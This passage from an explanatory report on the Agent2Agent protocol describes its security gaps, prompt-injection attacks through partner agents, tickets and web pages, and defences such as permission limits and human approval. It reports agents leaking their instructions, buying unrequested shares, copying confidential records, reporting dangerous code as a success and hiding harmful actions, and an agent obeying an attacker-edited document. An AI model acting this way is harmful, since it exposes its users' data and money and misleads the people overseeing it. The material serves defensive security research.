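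| Push notifications | Remote agent attaches the agreed credential, and client checks it | Remote agent refuses private network addresses | Remote agent stops after repeated failures |

Several protections against impostors are recommended but not required. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers out, but a planner that skips the certificate check could still open an encrypted connection to the wrong server.

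A remote agent must show clients only the tasks they have permission to see, but the company decides how to set those permissions. If it treats the whole university as one customer, a planner in another department could list the chemist's tasks and perhaps read her unpublished structures. She would have to ask the company how it separates users, because the specification recommends but does not require that it publish its policy.

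The Agent2Agent specification is not always consistent. One passage says that a client MUST check that a push notification concerns a task it expects, while another says only that it SHOULD. A2ABreak, a security analysis, identifies eleven more serious gaps.

The university can test some of the requirements, for example by sending a request without a token and seeing whether the property agent rejects it. Ghumare recommends a free tool, the A2A Inspector, that reports errors in an agent's card and messages. But no outside test can show whether the company keeps its customers' tokens secret.

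### How widely organisations use A2A

The number of organisations supporting A2A grew from just over 50 to more than 150 in its first year, according to the Linux Foundation. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud platforms for agents, so many companies can use it without installing anything new.

Like the chemist's task, some tasks on phones pass from one company's agent to another's. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect, which will let users start messages and calls through an assistant. These tasks are much shorter than the chemist's and may never leave the phone.

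People who build agents for businesses are less enthusiastic about A2A. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, Mohamed Khalfallah of the consultancy Emerton Data says his firm uses MCP heavily but has used A2A very little so far. His clients are still building agents that each do a single task. Matthias Zieger of the software company Digital.ai also says large companies are at a very early stage.

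Rijo reports that only five of 22 AI firms use A2A, though this sample is too small to represent the whole industry. He also reports that in online advertising, where buying and selling agents belong to different companies, the trade body IAB Tech Lab built its reference agents mainly around MCP, with A2A for conversational queries.

The two sets of evidence are compatible. A company can benefit from MCP by connecting an agent to its own database, but A2A is useful only when there is another agent to call. Cloud support and membership lists show that organisations are preparing for agents to call each other. A count of the tasks that agents send to other organisations would be better evidence of use, but the two foundations' announcements don't include one.

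The lack of an agent identity that works across vendors may also be holding companies back. Zieger considers this a bigger problem than coordinating agents' work. If an agent passes a task to others and one of them changes a company's live systems, he says, "you have to have a lot of trust".

### The case for a smaller standard

Sharma and colleagues argue for a small core of existing web standards, which they call the Web of Agents. It has four components: messaging between agents, a way for agents to understand how to interact, management of state from one exchange to the next, and discovery.

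The practical case for this is strong in science. The university, the company and the laboratory already have web servers, domain names and certificates, and staff who know how to secure them. They could also agree on a small core more easily than on a complete system, and still experiment with what they build on top of it.

A2A follows much of this approach. It uses HTTP and JSON, and an agent can publish its card on an ordinary web server. But A2A is now well beyond a minimal core. It has eleven operations, three ways to encode them and five types of login, and each added option is another way for two organisations to make incompatible choices.

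Some of that complexity is useful. Without the "auth required" state, the company and the laboratory would have to invent their own way to ask the chemist for permission, and the next pair of organisations would invent another. A smaller standard would also not add what A2A lacks, including a common registry, shared definitions of skills and an identity the laboratory could recognise when a request arrives through the company.

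## A2ABreak: eleven security gaps in the Agent2Agent specification

The A2A specification makes many protections optional, so an agent may be insecure simply because its developers left some out. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that would remain even if developers included every protection. They analysed version 1.0.0 of the specification and found eleven ways one party could harm another while both followed every rule.

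### An adversary who obeys the rules

The adversary in this study has a valid login, sends only messages that A2A allows, follows every MUST and SHOULD in the specification, and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed Agent Cards. All the other parties do the same, and nobody's software has a bug. This differs from the usual attacker in security research, who forges messages, steals passwords or exploits bugs. The adversary may run a client agent, a remote agent, or an intermediate agent that acts as both. In the chemist's case, it could be another customer of the property-prediction company, or the company itself.

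This assumption excludes many familiar problems. An agent that sends a notification to a private network address has ignored a recommendation, so its mistake doesn't count as a gap in the specification. An attack reveals a gap only if it uses permitted steps to defeat one of the specification's own security goals and no rule, not even a recommendation, prevents it. Testing one company's agent for bugs would not reveal such a gap. If the company closed the gap in its own software, other developers working from the same specification could still leave it open.

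### From 929 statements to eleven findings

The researchers used language models for most of the work and had people check the results between stages. First, the models turned the specification into 929 short, structured statements. One pass collected definitions, such as the list of task states, and another collected sentences containing words such as MUST, SHOULD or MAY. The software then compared each statement with the original text to catch invented or misread rules.

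Most of the statements only describe data, such as which fields a message needs. The other 283 describe how an interaction progresses, and the researchers used them to build a finite-state machine, which maps the states an interaction can be in and the events that move it between them. For example, one transition takes the chemist's task from "working" to "auth required" when the property agent needs access to the supercomputer. The first version had 245 transitions, many duplicated. The final version has 37 states and 76 transitions, and covers everything from finding an agent to the end of a task.

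A model then searched the map for weak points, such as a transition that reveals data without checking permission. Five runs produced 17 different candidate attacks, and each had to pass four checks:

1. The attack follows a path that exists in the state machine.
2. The adversary can take every step while all parties comply with the specification.
3. No rule prevents the attack, not even a recommendation or an option.
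4. The missing protection is absent from the whole specification, not just from one section.

The automated checks accepted 16 candidates and rejected one. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, identified one as a duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules would have stopped the attack.

These counts account for the scores in the paper. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that were right: 11 out of 15 without the duplicate, or 73.3%. The F1 score combines precision with recall, the share of real gaps that the method kept:

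F1 = (2 × 11) / (2 × 11 + 4 wrongly accepted + 0 wrongly rejected) = 22/26 = 84.6%

The score of zero means only that the automated checks rejected none of the real gaps among the 17 candidates. Nobody has a complete list of A2A's flaws, so the score can't show how many the search missed. The checks were also lenient. Excluding the duplicate, they caught one of the five invalid candidates and left the other four for people to find.

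Lotfi and colleagues also tested how well their method builds state machines, using 14 older protocols that already had manually checked versions. It recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. If the A2A state machine is also missing transitions, the search could not have found attacks that depend on them. The method also produced several hundred transitions that weren't in the manually checked versions, which the researchers attribute to those versions being less detailed.

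For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had searched the map, only the text of the specification. In two runs it proposed nine attacks, all of which failed the checks, mostly because the specification already prohibited a step. The same checks had let four invalid candidates through, so this is fairly strong evidence that the map helps, although the test was small, with only two runs of one model.

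One full pass of the analysis cost about $41 in model fees, and reviewers checked each finding in about 15 minutes or less. An earlier project on mobile-phone standards needed about 2,800 hours of expert labelling. The A2A project could afford to repeat the analysis for every new version of the specification.

### Entering another client's context

In A2A, a task belongs to the client that created it, but the context that links related tasks has no recorded owner. Suppose a rival research group is also a customer of the company and has obtained the identifier of the chemist's context.

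1. The rival's agent logs in with its own valid credential.
2. It sends a message with the chemist's context identifier and no task identifier. A2A allows this as a way to start a new task in an existing conversation.
3. The property agent must reject a message if its context and task identifiers don't match. This message has no task identifier, so it passes.
4. The property agent creates a task for the rival and answers it using the chemist's conversation.

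The rival could ask for a summary of the solvents discussed so far and receive the chemist's unpublished structures. It could also write that the battery runs at 3 volts when it runs at 4.5. The property agent might then use the wrong voltage in the chemist's next task, and she would have no obvious reason to suspect the error.

The specification lacks a rule for who may use a context. Lotfi and colleagues propose that the remote agent record who created each context and reject messages from anyone else, unless the creator has given them access.

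The rival first needs the identifier. The specification suggests using a UUID, a long string that is usually random and impractical to guess, so the rival would probably have to find it in a log or a leaked message. But some developers use more predictable identifiers. A post from the Agentic AI Foundation describes a system that builds them from the names of the application, the user and the session, and a colleague could guess the first two. The developers chose this format because A2A has no standard place to say who is asking, and they warn that it works only because they control both agents.

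The gap is also somewhat narrower than the study suggests. Lotfi and colleagues state that A2A's mandatory permission checks apply only to operations on tasks, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a check on every request and mentions "tasks and other resources", which could include contexts. However, it lets each agent's developers decide what a caller may see, so a company that let all its customers access one another's contexts could still argue that it complied.

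### Losing the chemist's identity after the first hop

A2A messages don't identify the person behind a request, so each agent can identify only the caller immediately before it. In the attack Lotfi and colleagues describe, the agent in the middle of the chain is malicious.

The chemist logs in to her planner, which contacts the property agent with the university's credential, so the request no longer identifies her. The property agent contacts the simulation agent with the company's credential. When the simulation agent needs permission to use her computing time, it pauses its task and sends a request back through the company to the planner.

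By then, the request doesn't show which agent made it, whom it concerns or how many agents are in between. The chemist sees a request that seems to come from her own planner, and she can't tell whether the laboratory asked for this access or the company invented the request. A2A also doesn't send what she originally wanted to the laboratory's login server, so the server can't check whether the access is appropriate.

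The chemist might therefore approve access that she would otherwise refuse. If the credential passes through the company, the company could also keep a copy and use the laboratory's machines for its own work.

The theft is less likely if the credential goes straight to the agent that needs it, which is the default. For credentials sent inside messages, the specification recommends tying each one to the agent that asked for it. This should prevent the theft, since the study's adversary follows recommendations. Lotfi and colleagues reply that nobody can apply the recommendation along a chain if the request doesn't identify the agent at the far end. Their argument is good for credentials sent in messages but weaker for direct delivery, where the laboratory's login page can show which program will receive the token.

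A2ABreak proposes a signed token that records the original requester and every agent in the chain. An agent that pauses for permission would have to include this record, and each credential would work at only one service and only for the holder of a particular secret key. OAuth's token exchange could supply the signed token. An IETF draft suggests a related fix, in which short-lived signed tokens carry the requester's identity through a series of A2A calls, but the framework the draft builds on is meant for trusted domains.

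Either remedy could show the chemist's name to every agent that handles her request. The company might not want the laboratory to know who its customers are, so the organisations might prefer a token that identifies her only to the login server.

### Skills that nobody has checked

The third attack needs only a false description. A dishonest operator sets up an agent, publishes a card describing the agent as a predictor of electrode stability, and signs the card with a genuine key. The planner finds the card, checks the signature, logs in and sends the 200 structures. The agent keeps them and returns a table of made-up numbers.

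Every message in this exchange is valid. The signature correctly shows who published the card, but A2A has no way to show that the agent can do what the card claims. The chemist loses her unpublished structures and may spend weeks making solvents that don't work. If her planner passes the table to another agent, the false numbers spread.

Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a third party test agents and sign their individual skills. Each signature would specify the skill, the agent, its signing key and the period for which the signature is valid. Before sending a sensitive task, the planner would have to verify this signature with a key from its own list of trusted testers, not a key linked from the agent's card.

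For solvents, a testing body might compare the agent's predictions with unpublished measurements. Someone would have to pay for the test and repeat it whenever the company changed its model. An agent could also behave well during the test and keep customers' data afterwards. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy does not guarantee how an agent will behave once it is running.

It is debatable whether this is a flaw in A2A. A web certificate doesn't prove that a shop will deliver its goods, and few people would call that a flaw in the web's encryption. But A2A encourages agents to choose partners from their cards, without a person who might check a company's reputation first, so a false description can do more damage than on an ordinary website.

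### The other eight gaps

Lotfi and colleagues list the remaining gaps without describing a full attack for each. In the chemist's case, they might work as follows.

| Stage | Gap | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | No rule settles which signing keys to trust | The planner accepts an impostor's card because the impostor signed it with their own key |
| Task execution | An open stream can outlast a client's access | The company withdraws the planner's access, but a connection opened earlier keeps delivering results |
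| Task execution | Pieces of an artifact have no integrity check | Part of the results table changes or goes missing, and the planner doesn't notice |
| Task execution | A task can change between a permission check and the action it permits | Two requests arrive together, and one alters the task after the property agent has approved the other |
| Task execution | Clients need not prove that they own a notification address | A client makes the property agent send notifications to a stranger's server |
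| Interruption | An agent can ask for more access than the task needs | The property agent requests a whole research project's files in order to run twelve jobs |
| Interruption | Agents can delegate in a circle | Each agent waits for the next to obtain permission, and none can continue |
| Interruption | Paused tasks have no time limit | A task waits indefinitely for an answer and ties up the company's system |

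The last two gaps are less serious because they waste time and computing resources but don't expose data. Four of the eleven, including the loss of the chemist's identity, arise when an agent pauses a task, although pausing is the smallest part of the state machine.

Excessive access is also a problem in systems other than A2A that use OAuth. AGNTCY points out that OAuth doesn't limit a token's authority to the purpose of a task or end that authority when the task ends.

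### What the Alloy and TLA+ checks add

The researchers tested their three main findings again with two established tools for checking designs. They used Alloy for the findings on context ownership and skill claims. In Alloy, a designer describes a system's parts and rules, and the software searches for an arrangement that obeys the rules but breaks a desired property. The researchers used TLA+ and its companion program, TLC, for the finding on the chain of delegation. TLA+ describes how a system changes step by step, and TLC explores the possible sequences of steps.

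Each model included A2A's existing protections, and the software still found an attack in each one. When the researchers added their proposed rule, the software no longer found the attack. This shows that the three arguments are logically consistent and that each rule works in its model.

The formal checking doesn't show that the models match the specification, since Lotfi and colleagues wrote the models themselves. If they were wrong to think that the specification's mandatory checks exclude contexts, the Alloy model might contain the same error. The tools also can't measure how easily an attacker could obtain a context identifier, or how many companies already keep their customers' contexts separate. The researchers did not attack deployed agents. They leave three tasks for future work: reproducing each finding on running software, formally checking the other eight fixes, and testing whether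 the fixes would break existing programs.

### Who should write the access rules

Some evidence on context injection comes from real software. In March 2026, about six months before the study, amit-raut reported in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection* that A2A's Python software kit accepted a context identifier without checking who owned it. amit-raut also proposed a check, which developers would have to switch on, that would make the kit remember the first caller to use each context and reject others. An automated reviewer pointed out that the kit would keep its list of owners in memory, so after a restart an attacker could claim somebody else's context by using it first.

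The maintainers accepted that access to contexts needs control but didn't want the kit to impose a rule. One of them, mikeas1, wrote that authorisation for a context is "entirely up to the agent developer", because A2A doesn't require each context to belong to one user. Another, ishymko, explained that the kit doesn't store or fetch anything by context identifier. It passes the identifier and the caller's identity to the developer's code, which can check whether the caller may access that context. The kit records who owns each task because it stores tasks itself.

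There are good reasons for this division of labour. Several members of the chemist's group might need to work in the same context, and the specification gives team members watching one long task as an example of legitimate sharing. One company may set permissions by user and another by project or customer, so a protocol rule that suited the first could lock out the second's users. A2A was also designed to work with the access systems that organisations already have.

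But developers don't always do their part. In the same discussion, ishymko reported fixing "a few bad patterns" in the project's own sample code for connecting A2A to an agent framework. If the project's own examples needed correcting, other developers have probably made similar mistakes, and the chemist can't check for them from outside.

Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) had already argued in *Improving Google A2A Protocol* that the protocol itself should require safeguards, because agents from different developers will apply optional ones inconsistently. They wanted explicit user consent, short-lived credentials with narrow scopes, and a direct channel for sensitive data between the user and the service.

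Lotfi and colleagues reported the two findings they consider most severe, context injection and identity loss, to the A2A project and proposed fixes. They write that the project's technical steering committee has responded and that they are working with the committee on the specification, but they do not publish the response. There is no public sign yet of a new rule on either problem. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list protocol version 1.0.0 for a connector released on 2 November. A new requirement would more likely appear in version 1.1 than in a patch release such as 1.0.1, because patch releases are not supposed to affect compatibility.

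The software kits have gained better controls for tasks. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released* (2026) describes an addition to the Java kit that lets developers set permissions for each user. A later version, announced in Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released*, also checks whether a caller may read a task that a message refers to. Developers who use the kit get these improvements without waiting for the specification to change, unlike those who write their own software.

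The property company could keep its customers' contexts separate today without outside help. It can't fix the loss of the chemist's identity alone, because the university must send her identity in a form that the laboratory can verify. The case for a common rule is therefore stronger for identity than for contexts. Lotfi and colleagues make the same point, arguing that the protection works only if every agent in the chain applies it.

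Their fix for contexts also depends partly on solving the identity problem. It would tie each context to the client that created it and let the owner share access, which answers the maintainers' concern about groups. But if every planner at the university logs in to the company with the same credential, the company will record the university as the owner, and a planner in another department could still enter the chemist's context.

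## Experiments with hostile messages from a partner agent

If the A2A project closed all eleven gaps, the planner could verify that a table of predictions came from the property-prediction company and that nobody had altered it on the way. But the planner would still use a language model to read the table, and hostile text in the table could influence that model.

The planner's software puts the company's reply into the model's input, next to the chemist's request, the planner's own instructions and a list of the tools it can use. If a comment beside one of the molecules contains an instruction to send the group's notes to an outside address, the model may follow it, using the chemist's access rights. The company's login, signature and encryption would all work correctly. The company might even be honest, because a thief could control its agent or the agent could have copied the comment from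 elsewhere.

An attacker who puts a hostile line in a file or a single reply has only one attempt and must guess which tools the planner has. A hostile partner agent can instead ask questions first, change its approach after a refusal, and split a suspicious request into pieces that each look ordinary. A2A allows this because a remote agent may pause a task to ask for more information, and a context can carry a conversation over from one week to the next.

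### Questions that drew out a client's secrets

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, staged an attack by a hostile partner agent over A2A and named it agent session smuggling. According to the Japanese edition of its report, *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), the victim was a financial assistant running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could look up a user's portfolio and profile and buy and sell shares. It asked a hostile research assistant for market news. The research assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and had web search as its only tool.

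In the first demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions before it delivered the news. The financial assistant gradually gave away its instructions, the list of its tools and its whole conversation with the user. In the second, the research assistant added requirements to the task, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. The second attack assumed that the attacker already knew the financial assistant's tools, which the first attack would have revealed.

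The user received the news summary both times. The researchers could follow the exchange in between because their developer's screen displayed every step, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the summary.

The two demonstrations show that the attack can work, but Unit 42 gives no success rate and had not seen anyone use it outside the laboratory. Unit 42 is also part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that defend against such attacks. The team doesn't consider the weakness a flaw in A2A, since any protocol that lets agents remember a conversation carries the same risk. It rates MCP servers as less dangerous because they usually keep no history and have no language model to help them adapt. That advantage would shrink if the property company put a model-driven agent behind an MCP connection.

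The property agent could try the same approach on the planner. It might ask which electrode the battery uses, then which other solvents the group has tried, and then how those solvents performed. It needs to know the electrode to make a prediction, but the solvent results would reveal months of the group's research.

### A support ticket that reached a more powerful agent

An attacker can exploit even a benign agent if it can call on other agents with more access. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed this on ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for support tickets and other internal work. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November.

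Costello created an account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and put hostile instructions in the description of a new ticket. An administrator then asked an agent to deal with the ticket. That agent's job was to read and summarise tickets, but ServiceNow's software found another agent that could edit records. The two agents copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the new ticket, which Costello's account could read. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an account administrator rights and to email records out of the company.

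The agents were confused deputies, because they ran with the privileges of the administrator who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. David C cites a rule under which a model's privileges drop to the level of whoever wrote the text it is reading. That rule would have stopped the theft, because the attacker's account could not open the confidential ticket.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The attack depended on three default settings: the language model supported agent discovery, the platform grouped agents that shared a chat channel into one team, and it made them visible to one another. ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended the agents to behave this way, and clarified its documentation.

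AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this problem and doesn't report how often the attack worked. All the agents belonged to one customer on one platform, where they could find one another without a separate login. Agents at different organisations normally can't do that, but the property agent already has a login for the simulation agent. An attacker who gets a hostile line to the company could therefore use the laboratory's supercomputer in much the same way.

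### When one agent refuses and another complies

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how often such attacks succeed in systems where several agents work for one user. Typically, one agent reads files, another browses the web, another runs code, and an orchestrator decides which agent acts next. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are now out of date.

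The attacker controlled only a web page or a file. Its text imitated an error message and implied that running the attacker's code would fix the error. The agent that read the text reported it as a genuine error, and the orchestrator told the code-running agent to proceed. The researchers had altered the code-running agent to record a success instead of running the code.

The researchers tested five set-ups built with three free software packages, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They ran each combination of set-up, model, user request and error format ten times. The main web-page attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials on average, depending on the set-up. It succeeded in every trial against one set-up running on GPT-4o mini. The researchers tested data theft only on CrewAI, where it succeeded in 3% to 65% of trials.

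These rates are out of date, but the comparison with older attacks is still useful. Injection texts that earlier researchers had written for single agents succeeded at most 1% of the time on the same systems. When a user directly asked for the malicious code to be run, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. A developer who had tested only those two cases would have thought the system was safe.

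The weak point was how the agents reported to one another. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote it instead and a third agent ran it. In other runs, an agent noted that the code was dangerous but told the orchestrator that its task had succeeded, and the orchestrator gave the order to run it.

All the agents in these tests were honest and served the same user. In the chemist's case, a false error report could also cross between organisations. For example, the property agent might pass on a message that the laboratory's results will open only if the planner runs an attached script. The planner would have more reason to believe the message than a stranger's web page, because it comes from a partner with a valid login.

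### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in early 2026 in which twenty researchers interacted freely with six agents for two weeks. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine with its own storage and could use email, run commands and chat on Discord, a messaging service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people and some of the other agents could also write to it.

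In the most relevant attack, a researcher persuaded someone else's agent, Ash, to help write rules for the chat server. The researcher kept the rules in an online document, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory. When the researcher later added new rules, Ash followed them, tried to get other agents to shut down, and removed people from the server. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which could have given the researcher influence over that agent too.

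No message in this attack had to look dangerous. The document was harmless when Ash saved the link, and its author made it hostile later by editing it. The planner would face the same risk if it saved a link to the company's instructions for interpreting predictions and consulted them before each task.

Another researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. In a channel where the two had already talked, Ash checked the account's permanent ID number and refused to cooperate. Its suspicion did not carry over to a new private channel, where Ash accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the impostor administrative control.

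Pressure also worked on Ash, which had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained and rejected every remedy as inadequate, Ash went from offering to remove one name to deleting its records of all the researchers and promising to leave the server. But it refused to delete its entire memory, and it dropped the promise to leave as soon as its owner intervened.

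The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to broadcast hostile instructions to other agents, whether the researcher encoded them, put them in an image or disguised them as system commands. Agents can also pass on warnings as well as attacks. When a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug then warned Mira that the request looked like part of a pattern, and Mira said it would stop complying.

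Most of the sixteen cases that Shapira and colleagues describe are failures, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents fail in general, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses, did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and gave the agents unusually broad permissions. The cases also don't show which model is safer, because the researchers did not run the same tests on every agent. Most of the hostile messages came from people, so the study is better evidence of what persistent outsiders can do than of how a hostile agent would behave.

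### How well newer models resist

A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and AI developers produced better numbers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in tasks that involved using tools, writing code or operating a computer. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it triggered a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer.

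The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of attempts. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The financial assistant in Unit 42's demonstrations ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a stronger model might have resisted better.

Anthropic has published rates for several of its models. VentureBeat reported the rates for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) reported the rates for two later models.

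| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding task, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, against an attacker who adapts | 2.09% |
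| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, against an attacker who adapts | 0.41% |

Only the last two rows compare different models on the same test, a coding test on which the attack success rate fell by about four-fifths. Anthropic also says that Claude Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but it describes the model's overall resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Resistance has improved in 2026, but not evenly. The rows for Opus 4.6 show that the same model can be very safe in one setting and easy to mislead in another.

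A low success rate is also less reassuring when the attacker is a partner rather than a stranger. At 0.5%, an attacker succeeds about once in 200 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. A planner that consults the property agent every day would give a dishonest company hundreds of chances. However, the competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, though Unit 42's first demonstration suggests how a partner could get this information.

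Each attack in the competition had only one turn, so the results don't measure how well the models resist a partner that builds up influence over several turns. Gray Swan has kept running the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model from the AI company Reflection, lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August, followed by a three-week contest against agent products already in use.

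### Keeping instructions apart from data

Suppose the planner receives the property agent's table with a comment beside one solvent. The comment is an instruction to order a large quantity of that solvent and send the group's notes to an outside address. The planner could do both, because it can read the notes, place orders and send email.

One defence is to help the model tell the chemist's instructions from the company's data. Developers can put markers around outside text or train the model to give that text less authority. These methods make attacks harder but don't rule them out. Triedman and colleagues list several such methods but did not test them. Gray Swan's competition included SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta had trained to resist injection, and the attackers broke that too. Dziemian and colleagues also point out that attackers who adapt have beaten defences whose reported failure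 rate was zero.

It is safer to keep the hostile comment away from the model. An ordinary program could accept only an identifier, a number and a margin of error for each of the 200 molecules, and discard everything else. But it would discard useful comments as well. If the company wanted to warn that 12 of the molecules were unlike its training data, the two organisations would have to agree on a field for that in advance.

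A fixed format also doesn't protect against false numbers. If the company reports that an unstable solvent is stable, the message contains no instruction to detect, and A2A has no way to verify that an agent has the skills it advertises. The chemist would have to test a few of the molecules herself or compare the predictions with another source.

### Limiting what the planner can do after reading

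The planner could also give up its more dangerous permissions before it reads anything from outside. It then couldn't open the group's notes, place orders or send email, so obeying the comment would achieve nothing. This doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

AppOmni recommends that ServiceNow's customers use a version of this, grouping agents into small teams that each have only the abilities one job needs. An attacker could still mislead an agent, but only into doing what its own team can do. In Costello's test, the agent that read the hostile ticket would have found no agent on its team able to edit records. AppOmni doesn't report testing this arrangement, so the case for it is based on how the attack worked.

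Systems that divide work between agents are still vulnerable if the agents can send each other free text. The systems that Triedman and colleagues attacked already had separate agents for reading and for running code, and the hostile message passed from one to the other as an error report. The university could therefore restrict the reading part of the planner to passing on ten identifiers from the 200 that the chemist originally sent.

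Restricting the planner's permissions hinders it little when the task is to choose ten molecules from a list, which requires neither email nor a purchasing account. The restriction is a greater hindrance in open-ended research. If a prediction looked odd, a planner with full permissions could search the group's notes for an explanation, while a restricted one would have to stop and ask.

### Asking the chemist first

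A person can individually approve actions that need powerful permissions. AppOmni says its attacks worked only when agents could use their tools without supervision, and it advises customers to require approval for any tool that changes records or sends email. Unit 42 calls approval the most effective defence, provided the request appears somewhere the model can't influence, such as a fixed part of the screen or a phone notification.

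That condition is needed because a misled planner might describe the order as a routine purchase. In Gray Swan's competition, attackers regularly got agents to take a harmful action and then give an innocent account of it. The chemist should therefore see the supplier, chemical and quantity taken directly from the order, not the planner's summary.

An agent also has to ask the right person for confirmation. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who wasn't Ash's owner asked the agent to delete an email. Ash had no tool for that, so it proposed resetting its whole email set-up. It asked the researcher, rather than its owner, to confirm the reset. The reset cut Ash off from its email, but the message was still on the provider's server.

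Approval takes time, and a request sent at night has to wait until the chemist wakes up. If the planner requests approval for every small step, the chemist may start to approve requests without reading them. It makes sense to reserve approval for actions that cost money, release unpublished data or can't be undone. Neither AppOmni nor Unit 42 measured how often people spot a hostile request.

### Filters

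A filter checks incoming text or the agent's planned actions for signs of an attack. Filters are easy to add because the rest of the system can stay as it is, but the evidence for them is weaker. ServiceNow's protection was running when Costello's attack succeeded. With Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards that may have included more than filters reduced an attacker's chance of succeeding within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

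Unit 42 proposes a filter for hostile partners in which the client records the purpose of the original request, compares each new message with it, and ends the conversation if the partner strays too far. This would probably have caught the share purchase, which had nothing to do with a request for news. It would have more trouble with a property agent that asks which other solvents the group has tried, because that question is close to the subject of the request. Unit 42 doesn't report testing the filter.

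Filters can also block messages that the planner needs. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim and refused every other proof of identity that the researcher offered. But they would also have refused a real owner who had lost control of those accounts. A planner with a strict filter might discard a genuine warning from the company that someone had broken into its systems, because the warning would not be about solvents and would ask the planner to change what it was doing.

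## Academy and Globus: agents across US national laboratories

The agents in those experiments ran on servers that stay on all day and accept connections from outside. Supercomputers are harder to use this way because their operators close them for maintenance, jobs wait in a queue and stop when their time runs out, and firewalls block most incoming connections. A2A is designed for every remote agent to answer at a web address, which is impractical for much scientific work, according to *Empowering Scientific Workflows with Federated Agents* (Kamatar, Pauloski and colleagues, 2025).

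Academy is a free Python library from the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory. It launches agents on several institutions' machines and carries messages between the agents. It can use Globus, a family of research-computing services from the University of Chicago, to handle logins, transfer files and run programs on remote machines. An Academy agent can be any program, with or without a language model, that stores its state, performs named actions on request, and runs its own loops, such as checking every minute whether a job has finished.

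### Mailboxes for machines that are often offline

Every Academy agent and user has a mailbox, which is a queue of incoming messages. A server called the exchange stores the mailboxes. To call another agent, a program uses a handle, an object in its own code that stands for the distant agent. If the property agent and the simulation agent both used Academy, the twelve jobs would travel like this:

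1. The property agent calls an action, such as "simulate", on its handle for the simulation agent.
2. The handle turns the call into a message and puts it in the simulation agent's mailbox.
3. If the supercomputer is down for maintenance, the message waits.
4. When the simulation agent starts up again, it connects to the exchange, collects the message and submits the jobs.
5. It puts the results in the property agent's mailbox.

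The simulation agent opens the connection itself, so the laboratory doesn't have to let outsiders through its firewall. The property agent gets an error only if the simulation agent has shut down permanently.

Academy relies on other programs, called executors, to launch agents. One is Parsl, which requests processors from a supercomputer's queue. Another is Globus Compute, which lets a user run Python functions on a remote machine without logging in to it manually. An agent can save its state to disk and resume after an interruption, but its developers have to decide what it saves and how often.

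Research teams can run their own exchange or use one hosted by the Academy team, according to *ACADEMY*, a Department of Energy reference card. The choice matters for unpublished data. Encryption protects messages travelling to and from the exchange, but Kamatar and colleagues describe no way to hide them from its operator. The chemist could keep her 200 structures out of the exchange, because Academy can send a reference to the data through it and move the data itself by another route.

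### How a new agent gets its credentials

The hosted exchange relies on Globus Auth, an OAuth login server that many research services have shared since February 2016. Globus Auth sends a researcher to her own university's login page and relies on the university to confirm her identity. She can also link several accounts, such as those from her university, a supercomputer centre and Google. Tuecke, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues explain in *Globus Auth* that logging in with one linked account can give her the access of all of them. This is convenient, but a thief may need only the least protected account to get the same access. Tuecke and colleagues planned rules to limit what each kind of login could reach.

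In Academy, the agent gets an identity separate from the user's:

1. The user logs in through Globus Auth with her home institution's account.
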